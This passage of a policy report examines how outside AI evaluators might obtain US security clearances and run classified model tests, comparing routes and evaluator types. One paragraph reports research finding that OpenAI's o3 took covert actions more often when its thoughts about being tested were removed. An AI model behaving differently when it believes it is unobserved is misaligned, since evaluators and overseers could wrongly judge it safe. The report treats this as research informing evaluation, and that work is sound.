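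The evaluator also could not use this approval to win work elsewhere. DCSA will confirm it only to the agency that requested it and will end it when the need for access ends. If the NSA obtained limited eligibility for an evaluator to read one set of threat reports, the Department of Energy would have to make a new request before sharing its own reports.

### Limited eligibility with unmitigated foreign influence

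The exceptional kind is the determination under section 117.11(e) for an organization whose foreign influence remains in place. An evaluator might need one if a British foundation supplied most of its budget and insisted on approving its test plans. The contracting agency must confirm that access is essential and, under section 2004.34(i) of the eCFR, "accept the risk inherent in not mitigating or negating the FOCI."

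In this example, the agency would accept the risk that the foundation could use its power to obtain classified information or disrupt the classified work, with no special board or funding arrangements to stop it. Few officials are likely to accept that risk for an evaluator they could replace, but they might for one that had invented the only reliable test for a dangerous capability.

If the United States has no industrial security agreement with the country the influence comes from, the agency must show a compelling need in "extraordinary circumstances," and the evaluator must follow every provision of the NISPOM rule. An evaluator owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot use this route for proscribed information.

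Any release must also follow the national disclosure policy, which governs what the United States shares with other governments, so an agency would probably be reluctant to give the evaluator anything it would not share with Britain.

### Dividing the work

An evaluator can avoid clearance decisions if government staff do the classified part of the testing. For example, a nonprofit could write 300 questions about finding flaws in software, using only published examples. It would try them on a public model, settle the scoring rules and give an agency a copy of the questions and code. Cleared government staff would then add 100 questions based on classified threat reports, run all 400 on a government computer and review the results for classified information.

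The agency might then return the model's score on the 300 unclassified questions and a sentence on whether the model did better or worse on the other 100, or it might return nothing. Senator Budd points out in his letter that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers.

The nonprofit can check part of the work by running its own 300 questions on the same model. If it counts 180 correct answers and the agency counted 177, the two probably used similar setups. If the agency counted only 120, it may have tested a different version of the model, left safeguards on or made a scoring error. This comparison does not measure the quality of the 100 classified questions.

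The nonprofit could also publish a digital fingerprint of its test questions and code before the agency runs them. If the nonprofit later released the test, readers could confirm that nobody had changed it. They would still have to trust that the agency had used that version.

The nonprofit has a harder time improving its test afterward, because agency staff may be unable to give useful feedback. Telling the nonprofit that question 40 closely resembles a real attack, for example, could reveal what the government knows about that attack. The nonprofit's engineers also could not be in the room to fix software problems during a classified run, so they would have to make the code easy for others to use and answer questions remotely.

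Combining this approach with direct access would solve some of these problems. A researcher with an individual appointment could watch the classified run and judge whether the added questions measured the same skill. With the agency's permission, the researcher could then make a short public statement that the test had run as designed. The nonprofit would still have to trust its researcher's account, but that is better than relying only on the agency.

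### What outside parties could see and check

No public account appears to describe government staff running a nonprofit's test with classified material and returning a result. The closest documented cases involve companies.

In the nuclear safeguards project described earlier, Anthropic could see the National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs and check how well its filter recognized them. It presumably could not check whether the list left out signs that were too sensitive to share, so a filter could do well on Anthropic's tests and still miss some dangerous conversations.

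Scale AI saw much more of the chemistry test it developed with CAISI. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject, and Scale handled the questions and evaluated roughly 30 models. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale could check these results because it had the questions and the answers, but FedScoop does not mention a classified run. A Scale executive told the outlet that the government would have to analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

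CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers allow classified testing, but NIST has not said which parts of that testing the developers see. The government can also keep test material private without classifying it. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that grades models on exclusive data. An outside evaluator may therefore be unable to examine a government test even when nothing in it is classified.

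### Comparing the routes

Dividing the work suits an evaluator that exists mainly to publish, because the evaluator keeps control of its test and can report its own results. An evaluator that wants to know whether its public tests overlook real threats would learn more by sending a researcher into government, though the researcher could share little afterward. Limited eligibility is worth pursuing only if an agency already wants that particular evaluator enough to argue for it.

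| Route | Speed | Who may take part | Control over publication | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government appointment, exchange assignment or agency consultancy | Fast for someone with a clearance; otherwise often months | People the agency selects, normally US citizens | The agency | The individual only |
| Job or consultancy with a cleared organization | Similar, with a possible early start on temporary eligibility | Normally US citizens; in rare cases a non-citizen, up to Secret | The host and the contracting agency | The individual only |
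| Ordinary limited eligibility | No published time; key officials still need clearances | An evaluator that meets the other clearance conditions | The contracting agency | The organization and its cleared staff, for one contract |
| Limited eligibility with unmitigated FOCI | No published time; the agency must first accept the risk | An evaluator whose work the agency considers essential | The contracting agency | The organization and its approved staff, for one contract |
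| Divided testing | No wait for a clearance, but the agency must review the results | Any of the evaluator's staff, subject to export controls and the developer's terms | The evaluator for its own test and results; the agency for the classified run | Nobody at the evaluator |

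## Which kinds of evaluator are eligible

Research centers, universities, charities and companies can all hold a US facility clearance if they meet the nine conditions. The rules exclude outright only organizations that exist solely under foreign law. Whether other evaluators get a clearance depends mostly on whether an agency has a reason to sponsor them and whether anyone abroad has power over them.

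### Public evidence on named evaluators

Fortune (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio among the organizations that already have much of the expertise needed to test AI models independently. Public documents are a poor guide to whether any of them holds a facility clearance. Section 117.9 in the eCFR forbids a cleared organization to use its clearance for promotion, so an evaluator that has one may never mention it publicly.

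METR's published safeguards don't settle whether it or any of its staff are cleared, since an uncleared organization can also receive developers' secrets.

Apollo Research specializes in detecting deception by AI models. Its article *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Apollo works with all the frontier AI labs on tests before release. The article asks for access to models' unedited reasoning and internal states, and suggests that such tests could take place in protected, isolated environments. It does not mention clearances or Apollo's funding.

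RAND and MITRE are easier to place. Both are nonprofits that run FFRDCs for the Defense Department, and those centers do classified work.

### FFRDCs and similar research bodies

An established defense FFRDC is the evaluator most likely to be eligible, because its parent organization normally has a clearance already. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counts 41 centers sponsored by 12 agencies. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. Together the centers did more than $31 billion of federally funded research in fiscal 2024.

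A defense center's main obstacle is getting permission to do the work. Its primary sponsor must approve every project before it goes on contract. The centers are also supposed to do only what other contractors cannot, and they may not use their privileged access to compete for federal research contracts. A private evaluator could reasonably object if an agency proposed assigning a center a test that the evaluator could run. The agency might answer that the evaluator has no clearance or secure computers.

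An agency has to create an FFRDC, after making sure that neither the government nor the private sector can do the research effectively, so a young evaluator cannot solve its clearance problem by declaring itself one. The first contract may run for up to five years, and the agency can renew it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has operated under the same contract since 1964.

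The center's status also does not exempt its parent from a review of foreign ties. If the center is part of a larger nonprofit, DCSA has to consider that nonprofit's board and income. A foreign foundation's grant for an unrelated project would still belong on the SF 328, though it would probably matter little if the nonprofit gets most of its money from the US government.

### University laboratories

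A university laboratory is usually legally part of the university, so the university has to hold the clearance. Under section 117.9, if an organization has several facilities, its home office must be cleared to at least the highest level that any of them holds. For a twelve-person laboratory to do Top Secret work, the university would therefore need a Top Secret clearance.

If a university already has a facility clearance, a laboratory there needs a classified contract, cleared researchers and a place to do the work. If the university doesn't have one, even a small laboratory project would trigger a review of its president, trustees, foreign gifts and overseas partnerships. Few universities would go through that for one contract. It would be more practical to set up a separate cleared entity or have an existing cleared center employ the researchers.

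Some universities have a closer relationship with the Defense Department through University Affiliated Research Centers. Gallo describes 15, all sponsored by parts of the department. They resemble FFRDCs but must make education part of their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for other contracts. A center typically receives more than $6 million a year from its sponsor without competing for it. An AI laboratory at one of these universities should ask the center first, since the center already has a sponsor and staff who understand the forms.

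Universities can meet the organizational requirements more easily than the restrictions on personnel and publication. Doctoral students on visas ordinarily could not join a classified test, and any student who did could not put the results in a public thesis. A university laboratory would do better to keep its students on an unclassified version.

### US nonprofits with domestic donors and citizen leaders

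Suppose a nonprofit in California has thirty employees, an American executive director, a board of US citizens and no foreign donors. It is eligible in principle, since nothing about its structure disqualifies it. Its foreign-ties form should be short, but its leaders would need clearances, which take months.

No agency has to sponsor the nonprofit. An official who needs a classified test can use an FFRDC that already has cleared staff and a contract. To win the work, the nonprofit would have to offer something the FFRDC cannot do, or cannot do as well.

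The ability to detect whether a model behaves differently under test might justify sponsoring an evaluator for a facility clearance. When Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove thoughts about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 percent to 24.2 percent. An agency whose classified test ignored this effect could conclude that a model was safer than it was. If its usual contractors had no experience testing for the effect, the agency could explain to DCSA why it needed a specialist.

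The right skills alone do not show that METR or SecureBio is eligible. Eligibility also depends on facts that nonprofits seldom publish, such as their directors' citizenship and who controls their largest donors.

### US nonprofits with foreign donors or non-citizen leaders

Suppose the same nonprofit gets 8 percent of its revenue from a foundation in the Netherlands. It would probably still be eligible if the foundation had no say over its board or tests and the nonprofit could survive without the grant. If the foundation supplied 60 percent, the nonprofit would probably have to replace much of that money before it could be eligible. Eligibility is less certain here than for a purely American nonprofit because DCSA has wide discretion.

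A non-citizen executive director is a bigger obstacle than most foreign grants. The nonprofit would not be eligible for an ordinary clearance until a US citizen took over the post. Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, a contractor can ask to waive a provision of the NISPOM rule if it explains why compliance is impractical and offers another safeguard. But a waiver would not change the separate executive order that limits personnel clearances to US citizens.

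Non-citizen researchers are a smaller problem, since most can keep working on unclassified projects. If the agency wanted one of them on a Secret contract, the nonprofit would need a limited access authorization. Before the nonprofit applies, DCSA requires either a written decision on what the researcher may see or an export license. It also requires an approved technology control plan and an investigation at the level used for Top Secret clearances, even though the researcher can see nothing above Secret.

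### US affiliates of foreign evaluators

A foreign evaluator can meet the requirement to be a US organization by incorporating an affiliate in a state such as Delaware and giving it an American office. Registering a San Francisco branch of a London organization would not be enough, because the branch would still exist under British law.

If DCSA decided that the affiliate's British parent also needed a clearance, the parent could not get one, because it is not organized under US law. The affiliate's application therefore depends on excluding the parent from classified information and limiting the parent's power over the affiliate's board, staff and budget.

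Daily work would also have to change. Section 117.19 of the NISPOM rule, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *International security requirements*, bars a contractor from giving foreign persons any nonpublic US government information, even if it is unclassified, unless the contract provides for it. An affiliate with five staff in Washington might run test software that colleagues in London wrote, but it could not send them the agency's unpublished test plan to help fix a bug. It should ask for a contract that permits the exchanges it needs.

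The affiliate also could not have a foreign employee do the classified work from London, because DCSA prohibits contractors from assigning foreign nationals outside the United States to programs that involve access to classified information.

An affiliate with its own American chief executive, engineers and money has a reasonable chance of getting a facility clearance, but one that exists mainly to sign contracts for the London office has very little. It should help if the parent is based in a close allied country, but that would not make up for the affiliate's dependence on the parent.

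### Evaluators organized only abroad

An evaluator that exists only in Britain fails two of the nine conditions, because it is neither organized under US law nor located in the United States. It would still fail them if it had cleared British staff and American donors. But it can hold a clearance from the British government, and the United States may rely on that clearance for a particular contract.

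Britain's version is also called a facility security clearance and used to be known as List X. It covers companies that hold government information classified Secret or above at their own premises in the UK. A company cannot apply for itself and must be sponsored by a government contracting authority or an existing contractor. The authorities consider foreign ownership and control as well as physical security. The company must make a board member and a security controller responsible for protecting the information, and both should normally be British nationals. Staff need their own vetting, usually a Security Check for Secret material and Developed Vetting for frequent access to Top Secret.

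Because the British clearance applies to premises, a London evaluator whose staff worked only at a government site might need personal vetting but no facility clearance, although an American evaluator doing the same work for the US government would need one. A British evaluator with its own secure rooms would have to keep them up to standard, so a small organization would have good reason to use the government's rooms instead.

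The United States and Britain have agreements that require each government to give the other's classified information substantially the same protection. These agreements do not commit either government to share anything, and they do not authorize the release of any particular document. A British clearance is therefore evidence that an evaluator can protect American secrets, but a US official still has to decide whether the evaluator may see them.

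If the official agrees, a cleared American contractor could hire the British evaluator for classified work in these steps:

1. The US agency specifies what the contractor may disclose, and the contractor obtains export authorization before negotiating the subcontract.
2. The contractor asks DCSA to confirm the evaluator's clearance. DCSA asks the British security authority, since the two companies may not settle this between themselves.
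3. The contractor puts the required security terms and classification guidance into the subcontract and sends DCSA a copy.
4. The governments transfer the material through official channels or another method they both approve.
5. The contractor asks for a new confirmation of the clearance every year.

The evaluator could use the information only for that contract and could not share it without permission. The contractor could not reuse the disclosure guidance on its next project unless the agency agreed in writing. DCSA notes that these confirmations are typically for work abroad, so a test run inside an American intelligence facility would need further arrangements.

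For one classified project, this approach would probably be easier than creating a US affiliate if the evaluator already had a British clearance. An affiliate makes more sense if the evaluator wants a long series of American contracts or needs information that the United States would not release to Britain.

An American nonprofit could also seek a US facility clearance to work with classified British information, because section 117.9 lets a foreign government's requirement justify one. It would still need an American agency or cleared contractor to sponsor it. It would have to store the British material separately from US material and get Britain's written consent before showing it to a citizen of a third country. A French engineer, for example, could not see it without that consent, even with permission to see some American information.

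Most British evaluators will need none of this, because they test unclassified models under private agreements. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, proposes common security controls for that work, including access that expires and is limited to what the test requires. It also recommends that security concerns should not delay tests that matter for safety. If developers adopted common controls, a London evaluator could prepare to work with several developers at once, but it would still need government approval to see classified material.

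### Commercial evaluators

A commercial evaluator is eligible on much the same terms as any other American company. It has two advantages over a young nonprofit. It is more likely to have sold services to an agency that can sponsor it, and the standard measures for foreign ownership were written for companies with shareholders. If a Japanese venture fund owned 8 percent of the company and held a board seat, DCSA could limit the fund's power with familiar measures. Larger companies can also spread the cost, since a group with several cleared subsidiaries may use one insider threat official for all of them.

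Commercial evaluators can do substantial government work. Scale AI, for example, has a partnership with CAISI and began a pilot program with the Defense Department in February 2024 to evaluate models for military use. Public accounts of this work do not establish whether Scale holds a facility clearance, though its defense work would give it an obvious reason to seek one.

Scale has also run evaluation projects with Britain, South Korea and other governments, according to Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). A company with such contracts would have to disclose them on the SF 328. Payments from friendly governments for ordinary testing should not disqualify the company, but it would have to show that those customers could not direct its classified work or learn about it.

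The more serious doubt about commercial evaluators is whether they are independent of AI developers, which the FOCI rules do not address. Scale has worked with leading developers since 2023, and Meta, which makes its own models, bought a 49 percent stake in the company in 2025. Because Meta is American, its stake does not create a FOCI problem, but it would create a conflict of interest if Scale tested a model from Meta or a competitor. The contracting agency would have to deal with that conflict separately.

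Scale wants the government to make outside evaluators the "backbone" of a national testing system and to commission tests before a crisis. It has an obvious commercial interest in this proposal, but its complaint that developers control what gets tested and disclosed also applies when nonprofits depend on developers for access.

### The proposal to use FFRDCs as assessors

The October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would give much of the classified testing under Executive Order 14409 to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

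The full memo, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, divides the work into five stages:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns it to a center, and the developer gives the center access.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the logs and code.
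4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each standard, falls short of it or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is a covered frontier model.

The memo estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It projects 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. At that rate, the later budget would come to about $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation. The work would need 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows the Defense Department to buy from its centers. These figures are rough because the department does not publish how many staff-years each center gets.

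The Federation argues that the centers have no stake in the result because their agreements limit outside work and developers do not pay them. This argument is strong for the centers themselves but weaker for their parent organizations. Gallo explains that the restriction on competing for federal research contracts does not extend to an FFRDC's parent. Parent universities such as MIT and Carnegie Mellon can also accept money from AI companies for other research. The Defense Department should check the parent's income from developers before it assigns a model to a center.

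The centers are much less independent of the government. Federal rules require them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest, but also to disclose all their activities to their sponsor. The sponsor approves the work, pays for it and decides whether to renew the contract. Another memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, describes this closeness as an advantage because a long partnership "ensures alignment with government priorities."

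Suppose the Defense Department has chosen a model for its own staff and wants it released quickly. A center finds that the model exceeds the cyber threshold, which could delay the release. The center would be reporting unwelcome news to the department that funds it, and the NSA, which makes the final decision, belongs to the same department. A long contract and a professional reputation would give the center some protection, but not much if officials stopped assigning it models.

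The Federation concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on letting the NSA director both set and apply the standard. That seems right, because a separate team might catch technical errors, and a later reviewer could use its saved logs to see whether the director had departed from the evidence. But the report would go only to officials, so developers and the public would still have to trust the result. The government could strengthen the proposal by having a center sponsored by the Energy Department repeat some of the tests, and by giving the reports to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

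The memo's comparison with FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, is also imperfect. In both systems, an outside assessor reports and a government official decides. But a cloud company usually hires its own FedRAMP assessor, so the financial pressure on the assessor comes from the company under review, whereas an FFRDC would face that pressure from the government.

### The accreditation proposal

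Eleven days earlier, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper by different writers, had proposed a broader system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers' models. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system and could no longer choose their own auditors.

This would address a weakness that the FFRDC proposal mostly avoids by excluding private evaluators. Many assessors are small and depend financially on the companies they evaluate, as Tech Policy Press points out. If a developer could neither pick its auditor nor withhold payment after a bad result, the auditor would have less reason to soften its findings. The fees would still come from the industry, though, and developers could decline to join.

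The two proposals differ in how much they rely on federal agencies. The clearinghouse memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence and expertise and that partisan influence over them has grown. It therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. The October memo leaves the decision with the NSA and has Defense Department-funded centers do the testing, which makes its plan more exposed to partisan influence.

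The clearinghouse would open far more work to a nonprofit evaluator than the FFRDC plan, which offers it no obvious role. Accreditation would let the nonprofit audit unclassified models, but to use the NSA's classified questions it would still need a facility clearance, which requires a sponsor, cleared leaders and a review of its foreign ties. The government could adopt both proposals, with accredited auditors testing models for the public and FFRDCs running the classified cyber tests.

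### Verdicts by type

The confidence ratings describe how clearly the rules and public evidence support each verdict. They are not estimates of an applicant's chance of success.

| Type of evaluator | Verdict | Main obstacle | Likely remedy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC or similar research body | Eligible, and its parent usually already has a clearance | Sponsor's approval of the work, and limits on competing with private firms | A task order under the existing contract | High |
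| University laboratory | Eligible through a cleared university or a separate entity | The university must hold the clearance | Work through an existing cleared center or affiliate | High if the university is cleared; moderate otherwise |
| US nonprofit with domestic donors and citizen leaders | Eligible | No sponsor | Offer an agency a skill its current contractors lack | High on eligibility; low on finding a sponsor |
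| US nonprofit with foreign donors | Probably eligible after changes | Dependence on a foreign donor, or the donor's power over decisions | Amend the grants and replace essential foreign income | Moderate |
| US nonprofit with a non-citizen executive director | Not eligible for an ordinary clearance under that director | The director cannot hold a personnel clearance | Appoint a US citizen with real authority | High |
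| US affiliate of a foreign evaluator | Possibly eligible | The parent's control over the board, money and staff | Give the affiliate independent leaders and funding, and exclude the parent | Low to moderate |
| Commercial evaluator | Eligible | Foreign investors, and conflicts of interest with developers | Standard ownership measures and a separate conflict review | High on eligibility; moderate on independence |
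| Evaluator organized only abroad | Not eligible | Not organized or located in the United States | Use its own government's clearance for a particular contract | High |
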